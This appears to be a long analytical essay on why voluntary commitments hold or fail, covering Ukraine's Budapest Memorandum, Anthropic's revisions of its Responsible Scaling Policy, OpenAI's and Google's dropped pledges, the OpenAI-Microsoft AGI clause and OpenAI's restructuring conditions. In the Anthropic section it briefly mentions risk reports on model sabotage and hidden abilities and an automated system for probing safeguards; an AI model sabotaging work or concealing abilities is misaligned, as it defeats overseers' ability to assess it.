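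In February 2022 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Ukraine had tried and failed three times since 2014 to convene the signatories. Russia launched a full-scale invasion on 24 February and vetoed another resolution the next day. The United States and Britain sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons and imposed sanctions on Russia. The memorandum required neither, and many countries that had not signed it did the same.

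Ukraine never had operational control of the nuclear weapons it gave up in exchange for written assurances, so they were not a working deterrent. Its forces guarded the weapons, but Moscow kept the codes needed to launch them. Ukraine might eventually have gained control, since its factories had built Soviet missiles and guidance systems. But it would have had to maintain ageing warheads without the right facilities during an economic collapse, and would have risked sanctions or even an attack.

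This reply is largely right about Ukraine's disagreement payoff, which was much worse than the size of the arsenal suggests. But leverage also depends on what the other side stands to lose. The United States and Russia cared enough about removing the warheads to pay for it, so Ukraine had some leverage, though not enough to secure an American promise to go to war. It might realistically have obtained more money, or a slower handover that preserved its leverage for longer. By the time Ukraine sought a firmer guarantee, the warheads were gone, and in 2008 NATO declined to offer it a formal plan for joining.

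### Transferring control and giving a promise

When the stronger side promises to make a decision in a certain way, it still controls that decision, whereas a transfer of control gives the decision, or a share in it, to someone else. The settlements differed most in how much the weakening side could still do for itself afterwards.

| Weakening side | What it received | What it could do later |
|---|---|---|
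| Europe's poor, as unrest faded | The vote | Elect governments that would tax the rich |
| White South Africans | Temporary cabinet posts, provincial powers, property rights | Run a province, go to court, help block amendments |
| Ukraine | Fuel, money and written promises | Ask for consultations |

Ukraine was in the worst position. Russia could break its word simply by sending troops, and Ukraine could not use the memorandum to stop or punish it. By contrast, once the poor held a majority of votes, an elite that wanted to stop helping them first had to take the vote away or overthrow the government. Louis Napoleon needed a coup to do this in France. Such an open breach gives people a clear reason to resist, and their parties and elected representatives can still organise them.

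South Africa's settlement mixed both forms. The National Party's cabinet posts resembled a transfer of control but gave it only a voice in decisions that the ANC could make alone. The property clause was a written promise. It lasted partly because the courts had the final say on its meaning and because the ANC usually needed other parties' votes to change it. From 2004 to 2009 the ANC had enough seats to amend the clause alone but left it in place, so its own choice also protected landowners.

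These cases cannot show that the form of the agreement was decisive. South Africa had courts that its government obeyed, while no court could compel Russia. White South Africans also kept most of their wealth, which would have given them influence under almost any constitution. Russia could not have given Ukraine a vote on where to send the Russian army. The nearest equivalent would have been allied troops in Ukraine, which nobody was willing to provide. Early agreements between great powers over AI would face the same difficulty unless each side kept some means of stopping the other.

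An AI developer is easier to bind than Russia because it operates under a state's laws. Its researchers could ask for voting shares or a seat on a board that must approve certain decisions. These rights would be little more than a promise if management could issue more shares or abolish the board on its own, so the researchers should check who can change them.

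## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training and releasing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. It had made the promise on its own, so it could change the terms without asking anyone outside the company.

Anthropic made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic was the first AI developer to publish such a policy, and 11 others have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI.

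### Thresholds and safeguards

Anthropic built the policy from if-then commitments. It listed dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and matched each with the safeguards it would need before going further. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 required better protection against theft and misuse, which Anthropic later provided partly through classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined and planned to fill in the details when it knew more about the models.

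Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Explaining the policy, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. The passage is quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a LessWrong discussion, where a commenter thought the statement might be technically true but warned that people were reading a stronger claim into it.

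The 2023 policy also let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out that the second version, of October 2024, made this exception much broader. The promise to pause now depended on what competitors did, because Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any of them was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would also have to press the US government to regulate.

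### Who could change or enforce it

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Earlier versions had much the same procedure. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it can drop a promise without advance notice.

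The trust generally elects most of the board, so it could try to replace directors who weakened the policy, but it cannot veto changes to the policy's text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Enforcement is also internal. Employees can report violations anonymously, and the board receives a summary every quarter. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Before state laws on published safety frameworks took effect in 2026, outsiders had no clear way to penalise the company for breaking its policy.

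### Nine versions in three years

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Thresholds, required safeguards and the implied pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | More flexible testing, a broader exception for competition |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New thresholds for weapons and AI research |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Implied pause removed, roadmaps and risk reports added |
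| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer research threshold, and a statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The trust can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised research threshold, fewer employees guaranteed a fully unredacted risk report |

Version 3.4 was still the latest when Anthropic (2026) updated the policy's web page on 2 December.

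The early changes mostly made the policy more flexible. In a review of the first year (on an earlier copy of that page; Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted several small failures. It had completed one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and responded in part by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

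Anthropic made other changes just as a requirement was about to apply. Version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2 relaxed the standard for preventing theft by skilled insiders. It took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before Anthropic had to meet that standard for Claude Opus 4, its first model released with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that theft by a few such insiders had little effect on the risk, because far more people could misuse the model by getting round its safeguards. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that month was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

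Still, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, and says it developed its classifiers to comply with the policy. The promise therefore changed what the company did when compliance was expensive but affordable.

### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards in version 3.0 but weakened its promises about future ones. It no longer promised to hold back a model until it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It also turned some requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, which it would promote but not necessarily follow alone. One was security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights.

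The company also removed a threshold that it was close to reaching. Under version 2.2, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said it was becoming harder to be sure. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, based on AI doubling the speed of progress. In the meantime, Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which gave outsiders some of the information that the detailed case would have contained.

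### What replaced the pause

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It grades its own progress and describes the goals as "not hard commitments", but it does meet some of them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic planned to build a system that would find ways round its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It finished the system in October 2026, almost three months early.

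Every three to six months, the company also publishes a risk report on its public models and some that it uses only internally. In each report, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic can be frank about gaps in its argument. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes a section on the possibility that its models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. If Anthropic justifies a decision mainly by arguing that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report.

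An outside expert must review a report if the trust asks for it, or if a model has crossed the new research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Anthropic also let outsiders review a report before declaring that threshold crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, although METR could disclose any removals. METR still published its disagreement, so the public can learn something from an outside review that the company would not have said itself.

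An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay development because of what competitors are doing. The last row of this table follows from the other rows and is not in the appendix.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a model past the research threshold, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
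| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Match them, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that costs no more to adopt | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close, and at least one of them lacks strong safety measures | No promise to delay |

The last situation is the one that originally worried people most about AI competition. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where the appendix does not require it, but it keeps the decision for itself.

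Williams and Freund note that the old policy already made exceptions for competition, but started from a high level of safety that Anthropic could lower. The new one starts from a lower level that Anthropic may raise. The difference matters if several developers adopt the same rule. Suppose two companies would each rather be careful, provided the other is too. They can both remain careful if each promises to be careful until the other stops. But if each promises only to become careful once the other does, both can wait forever without breaking their word.

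### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In a TIME interview excerpted in Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Futurism quotes him as saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced this situation but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

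In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- **The thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
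- **Governments had not acted.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to require safeguards from everyone. Instead, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal safety regulation had made little progress.
- **One company might be unable to meet the higher standards.** The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

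Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a post. According to Williams and Freund, he accepted that moving away from the implied pause was the biggest change, but he stressed how much effort ASL-3 had taken and thought sufficient regulation was unlikely. Williams and Freund also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. Withholding that declaration could mislead the public about the risk.

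The argument about ambiguity is convincing. The promise depended on a measurement that nobody could make reliably, and Anthropic, which stood to lose from a pause, was taking the measurement itself. But it could have let an outsider make that judgement instead of dropping the promise.

The argument about competition explains less, since Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise in 2023. It had expected governments to be ready to help by the time the required safeguards became too expensive for one company. The promise therefore depended partly on regulation that did not come in time, and few of the people who relied on the promise would have understood this.

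### Whether it was ever a commitment

Critics replied that a promise is worth little if the company drops it once it becomes a disadvantage. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on a personal blog, accepts that Anthropic's reasoning was sound and that nobody had to lie, but objects that this still happened to the strongest commitment in the industry. The post also notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the month it revised the policy, and another $65 billion in May. The company clearly had more to lose from a pause than it did in 2023, but the timing does not show that investors asked for the change.

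Williams and Freund were also critical at first, particularly of the decision to drop the promise to pause, which they thought made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing such a model would have caused a scandal and perhaps led regulators to intervene. A report in which Anthropic admits the risk and defends the release would attract much less attention. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, because it would have cost the company so much.

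They also said that some people had lost trust in Anthropic, which had let them believe that the pause was more binding than it was. They worried that companies that had copied the old policy might now weaken their own without adding any transparency. In their view, Anthropic could also have made more promises that did not depend on competitors, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. They were also concerned that Anthropic would largely be assessing its own work.

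They became more positive after looking more closely. They valued the risk reports, especially the coverage of internal models, and thought the roadmap would make it easier to judge Anthropic's progress. They had never thought a pause very likely. They thought Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option because it was honest.

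Anthropic's fourth option was to keep the promise but require the trust's consent to use the exception. That would have preserved some flexibility while taking the decision away from the people under the most commercial pressure. Williams and Freund are right that an honest policy is better than an empty promise, but the promise was weak partly because Anthropic had designed it that way.

The critics are right that outsiders could not rely on the promise when it mattered most. But it was still a limited commitment, since Anthropic did take on the burden of the ASL-3 safeguards. Nobody outside the company knew how large a burden it would accept to keep the promise.

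### Delays without a promise

In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its new research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) quotes a share-sale filing in which the company based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The threshold is a doubling of the speed of AI progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. The old policy would have required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards ready for such a capability, pause, or use its exception. The new policy lets it continue development, but requires it to pursue ambitious security projects, keep comprehensive records of its AI development, test its models' alignment and publish the results.

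On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had nonetheless delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

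These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will make some sacrifices for safety without a binding promise. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own. But Anthropic chose the length of each delay and can end it at any time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and asks for legislation covering every developer.

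### OpenAI's computing power and Google's weapons pledge

Two other companies abandoned voluntary promises. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Both leaders of the team doing this research left in May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

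OpenAI had not said how much computing power the team would receive each year, so nobody outside the company could show when it had fallen behind. The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, which would be a shrinking share of the total as its data centres grew. The Pacific dockworkers had a similar problem with their fixed fund, but they could strike when the contract ended.

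Google's promise lasted longer. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both promises in February 2025. In explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, said that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI.

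The staff who had won the promise also seemed to have less influence by then. In 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after protests against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Employees had obtained the promise by threatening to withhold their work, but they had no right to block changes to it, so they would have had to organise another revolt to save it.

### What it cost to break the promise

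A bargain holds a developer to its promise partly because the other side can stop paying, stop working or go to court if the developer breaks it. Nobody outside Anthropic had given it anything in exchange for the promise to pause, so they had nothing to take back, and Anthropic had little at stake except its reputation.

Suppose a developer would lose 10 by pausing if its competitors also paused and 40 if they did not, and would lose 15 in recruits, customers and public trust by breaking its promise to pause. It would pause if its competitors did, but not alone. Competition leads it to break the promise by increasing what it would lose by pausing, even though it needs people just as much as before.

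A company can also reduce the damage to its reputation by openly changing a promise before it has to keep it. If a good explanation satisfied half the people who would otherwise object, the breach cost would fall from 15 to 7.5, and the developer would no longer pause even if its competitors did. For example, Williams and Freund, two informed critics, changed their minds and ended up fairly positive after Anthropic explained its reasons at length.

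Employees were the main group that had given something in return. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Other developers then take more interest in the same practice. Some recruits presumably turned down better offers, and when Anthropic changed its policy, they could not fully recover what they had given up. This resembles hold-up, although Anthropic had not promised any of them that the policy would stay the same.

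Amodei considers this pressure from recruits very strong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices to seem like a good fit. Even if every candidate is sincere, the pressure works only while developers compete for human researchers.

A stronger promise would have needed a penalty that did not depend on opinion. In the example, a deposit of 30 that the developer lost if it broke its word would raise the breach cost from 15 to 45, enough to make it pause alone. The developer could not avoid the loss by rewriting its policy if an outsider held the deposit and had to agree to any change. Anthropic would object that such a deposit could force it to stop while a less careful competitor took the lead. To address this, an independent body could have the power to suspend the promise when such a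 competitor really was about to take the lead. A long notice period for any weakening of the promise would burden the developer even less, and would give employees and governments time to respond while the old promise was still in force.

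## The clause that would have ended Microsoft's rights when OpenAI reached general intelligence

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without anyone's consent. OpenAI had promised to withhold its most powerful future technology from Microsoft, and because that promise was in a contract with Microsoft, OpenAI could not change it alone. This gave the public little protection, because Microsoft was the party that most wanted the terms changed. The two companies rewrote the promise several times and removed what was left of it on 27 April 2026.

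### What Microsoft could not have

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) said it needed capital for computing power but did not want to change its focus by building a product, so it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the companies' contract defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built one. Fortune (2024) quotes OpenAI's statement that such a system was "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft".

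OpenAI's founders worried about control of AGI before Microsoft became involved. In 2017 Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main donor, wanted to run a for-profit version of the company. Two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, described a commitment problem when they wrote to him that he might keep absolute control "despite current intent to the contrary". They also expected to lose their own leverage. Musk had suggested that their ability to leave was their greatest power, but they disagreed because a company on track to AGI would matter much more than any individual. The emails appear in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a list of exhibits from Musk's later lawsuit.

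The exclusion dealt with a similar worry about Microsoft, which *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of 'AGI'* describes as the risk that unlimited access to OpenAI's technology could concentrate too much power in one company. A cap on investors' profits protected the public's share of the money. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) reports that OpenAI's first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, with any excess going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI did not disclose Microsoft's cap. It said AGI would be worth many times the caps, so most of the value would go to humanity.

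Some Microsoft executives objected to the AGI clause in 2019 because they thought it arbitrary and unenforceable. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, accepted it because Microsoft was far behind in AI, according to *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (Jin, 2025).

### A definition in dollars

The companies had written an incomplete contract. Its definition of AGI did not settle whether "most" work meant most jobs or most wages, whether physical work counted, or how much supervision a system could need and still be autonomous. OpenAI's board had the power to declare AGI, which gave the residual control right over these questions to the side that would gain from a declaration.

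Microsoft had more to lose each year. It invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Testifying in Musk's lawsuit, Nadella called the decision a "one-way door". GeekWire reports that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. Nadella called the result "a massive dependency on OpenAI". In 2022 he had written that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft.

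Microsoft stood to do badly if negotiations with OpenAI failed. If OpenAI declared AGI, Microsoft could keep using existing models but risked losing access to all later ones, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The contract also barred Microsoft from developing AGI on its own until 2030. Microsoft was in the same position as an oil company whose host government can decide for itself when the concession ends.

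Microsoft obtained some protection in return for its later investments. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports from the trial that Microsoft could place 20 employees inside OpenAI and take part in major decisions affecting sales of the technology. The companies also agreed on a new test for AGI in 2023. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. TechRepublic describes the profit threshold as an alternative to the board's declaration, so it is unclear how much discretion the board kept.

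The profit test resembled Maskin and Tirole's proposal to write contracts in terms of payoffs, but it measured only what AGI would be worth to investors. If competition kept prices low, OpenAI could build a system that did most human work without earning $100 billion, and Microsoft would keep its rights to the technology the exclusion was meant to withhold. A harmless product could also end those rights if it was profitable enough. Because the test depended on what the systems were able to earn, someone would still have had to forecast those earnings.

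The board also probably could not have used its power. In November 2023 it fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, hundreds said they would go, and the board reinstated Altman five days later. Sutskever, who had voted to remove him, testified that he changed his mind because he feared the turmoil would destroy the company. A board in that position would have struggled to cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable technology.

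### The terms of October 2025

Jin reports that by June 2025 Microsoft was trying to remove the clause or obtain exclusive access to OpenAI's technology even after it reached AGI. OpenAI also had reasons to bargain, because it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a more conventional company and Microsoft could veto any major fundraising that diluted its shares. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* notes that the clause gave OpenAI leverage in these talks, since its board could threaten to declare AGI and leave the contract.

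On 11 September, Microsoft (2025) published a three-sentence joint statement that announced a non-binding memorandum but gave none of its terms. The binding agreement followed on 28 October, and Microsoft (2025) listed its main provisions. An independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The companies did not say what criteria the experts would use or, as *OpenAI has an AGI problem* points out, who would choose them.

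The panel's decision would have affected fewer of Microsoft's rights than a declaration under the old contract. The table compares those effects with the terms that replaced them six months later.

| Microsoft's right | October 2025 terms, if the panel verified AGI | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Continues through 2032, including models built after AGI | Continues through 2032 |
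| Exclusivity of that licence | Ends | Ends at once |
| Access to confidential research methods and internal models | Ends (in 2030 if the panel has not verified AGI by then) | Not covered in the announcement |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Ends | Continues through 2030, up to a total cap |

The part of the AGI clause that mattered most to the public ended in October 2025, six months before commentators declared the clause dead. Microsoft gained a right to the models that the 2019 contract had withheld from it, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails" that neither company defined in the announcement. The terms that still depended on AGI mostly concerned exclusivity, research secrets and revenue. The companies also removed the cap on Microsoft's returns that October.

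Both sides gained from the exchange. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing business. Microsoft could also pursue AGI alone or with other partners. OpenAI got its restructuring, and Fortune reports that it escaped a restriction on raising capital that dated from 2019. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

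### From "unchanged" to gone in two months

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and partners. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion and would distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. In a joint statement with Microsoft the same day, OpenAI (2026) accurately said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had arrived were unchanged, but did not promise to keep them that way.

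Microsoft was concerned that the Amazon plan might breach its Azure contract. Altman and Nadella personally negotiated a new agreement over the following weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which cites The Information. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published identical terms, under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Neither company mentioned AGI or the expert panel, but Willison and others concluded from the quoted phrase that the clause had ended.

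OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider. It would still pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue, but only up to a total that The Information put at $38 billion. A declaration of AGI could no longer end those payments. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure.

The settlement reduced each company's hold over the other without ending it. Foley notes that OpenAI's commitments made up about $280 billion, or 45%, of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders. In August, Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported an analysis of how much of Microsoft's AI revenue still came from OpenAI.

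### A beneficiary who was not a party

The exclusion was meant to protect the public, but only OpenAI and Microsoft had signed the contract, so they could trade the exclusion away whenever that benefited them both.

Suppose access to AGI is worth 60 to Microsoft, and keeping Microsoft out is worth 50 to OpenAI. The public would lose 30 if Microsoft got access, because power would be more concentrated. If Microsoft pays OpenAI 55 to drop the exclusion, each company gains 5, but the three parties together are 20 worse off. Neither company has to act in bad faith, because neither bears the public's loss. If the public had a representative with a veto, the companies would have to offer at least 30 for its consent. They would gain only 10 between them from the deal, so they would not make it.

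OpenAI's nonprofit was supposed to be that representative. Its 2015 founding articles committed it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and ruled out private gain. A board that treated the public's loss as its own would have demanded at least 80 in this example, more than Microsoft would pay. But the nonprofit's board also oversaw a company that needed Microsoft's consent to raise money. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026.

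People outside the two companies had little chance to object. Courts rarely let members of the public enforce a private contract just because they would benefit from it, and the public could not read this contract until it became a trial exhibit, shortly after the companies had dropped the clause. Musk sued as a donor, arguing that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust with Microsoft's help. The judge confined the trial to that question and, The Information reports, barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. State attorneys general can act on behalf of a charity's beneficiaries, and two of them negotiated over the 2025 restructuring, but neither was a party to the AGI clause. Similarly, the young dockworkers of 1960 had no vote when the men who did sold the work rules.

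### Whether the public lost much

A defender of the companies could reply that the clause would never have worked. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. Two months later he and his chief scientist set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" at that point, according to The Decoder. With billions of dollars depending on such a vague word, a declaration would probably have led to years of litigation. The clause also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI too early and Microsoft a reason to deny it, so it was a poor way to learn whether a dangerous technology had arrived.

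The exclusion also would not have given AGI to the public. It kept the technology from Microsoft but left OpenAI free to sell or license it to someone else, so it might only have concentrated power in a different company. Microsoft's present licence is non-exclusive and has an end date. According to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026), Microsoft is also building its own frontier models. It may therefore reach AGI without OpenAI.

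This reply is largely right about the licence, but the cap on profits was different because anyone with the accounts could have applied it. Microsoft's planning documents from January 2023 projected a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion, with a 20% annual increase from 2025. If those figures reflected the cap, Microsoft's limit would have reached about $190 billion by 2029. If OpenAI were worth $2 trillion by then and Microsoft still owned 27%, its shares would be worth $540 billion. Under the old terms, profit above the investors' caps belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit now owns shares that also rise in value, but Nadella acknowledged that Microsoft's stake is larger.

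The companies were also able to write precise terms when their own interests required it. They replaced AGI with two dates and a sum of money. In October 2025 they had set limits on computing power for models that Microsoft might build with OpenAI's technology before a declaration of AGI. They could have defined the exclusion the same way, for example by withholding any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Such a limit would have needed regular revision as training methods improved, and an outside body that had to consent to any change. Without that body, a clearer clause might have been even easier to trade away, because both companies would have known exactly what it was worth.

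## Conditions that two attorneys general set for OpenAI's restructuring

Nobody represented only the public in the talks between OpenAI and Microsoft. In OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, state attorneys general did, because they supervise charities and a charity controlled the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 commitments in return for allowing the restructuring. Anthropic was able to withdraw its promise to pause unilaterally, but OpenAI cannot do that with these commitments. However, the two states bargained when OpenAI urgently needed their approval, and they have had less leverage since.

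### Why OpenAI needed two states' approval

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation in Delaware, where the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also had authority over OpenAI because he supervises charities that do business or hold assets in his state.

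In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new for-profit company should run its business, while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health and education. The nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, points out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the states would then have lost nearly all their oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had begun a review in October 2024. In May 2025, after pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

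A long dispute with the states could have cost OpenAI at least $20 billion in investment. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, had agreed in spring 2025 to invest up to $40 billion, but could cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. If the states had objected and gone to court, OpenAI might have missed that deadline even if it eventually won. Investors who had supplied $6.6 billion in October 2024 could also reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. SoftBank finalised a $41 billion investment two months after the approval, according to Bizz Buzz's *From nonprofit idealism to corporate power*.

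The states also had something to lose. California's agreement with OpenAI mentions thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year for the local economy, and its first term keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state. California Attorney General Bonta mentioned that commitment alongside safety in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Some campaigners wanted him to go much further. A coalition quoted in the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* argued that he could make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets, which the coalition valued at over $300 billion, to other nonprofits.

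### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI's nonprofit agreed to a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025. The next day, Delaware's attorney general announced a statement of no objection with nearly the same conditions. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

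| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Lasts only while the nonprofit keeps its special shares |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | OpenAI has not explained publicly what counts as a safety decision |
| Safety committee | A committee of the nonprofit can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds | The contract that gives it a right of approval is not public |
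| Boards | Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not sit on the company's board | Everyone else can sit on both |
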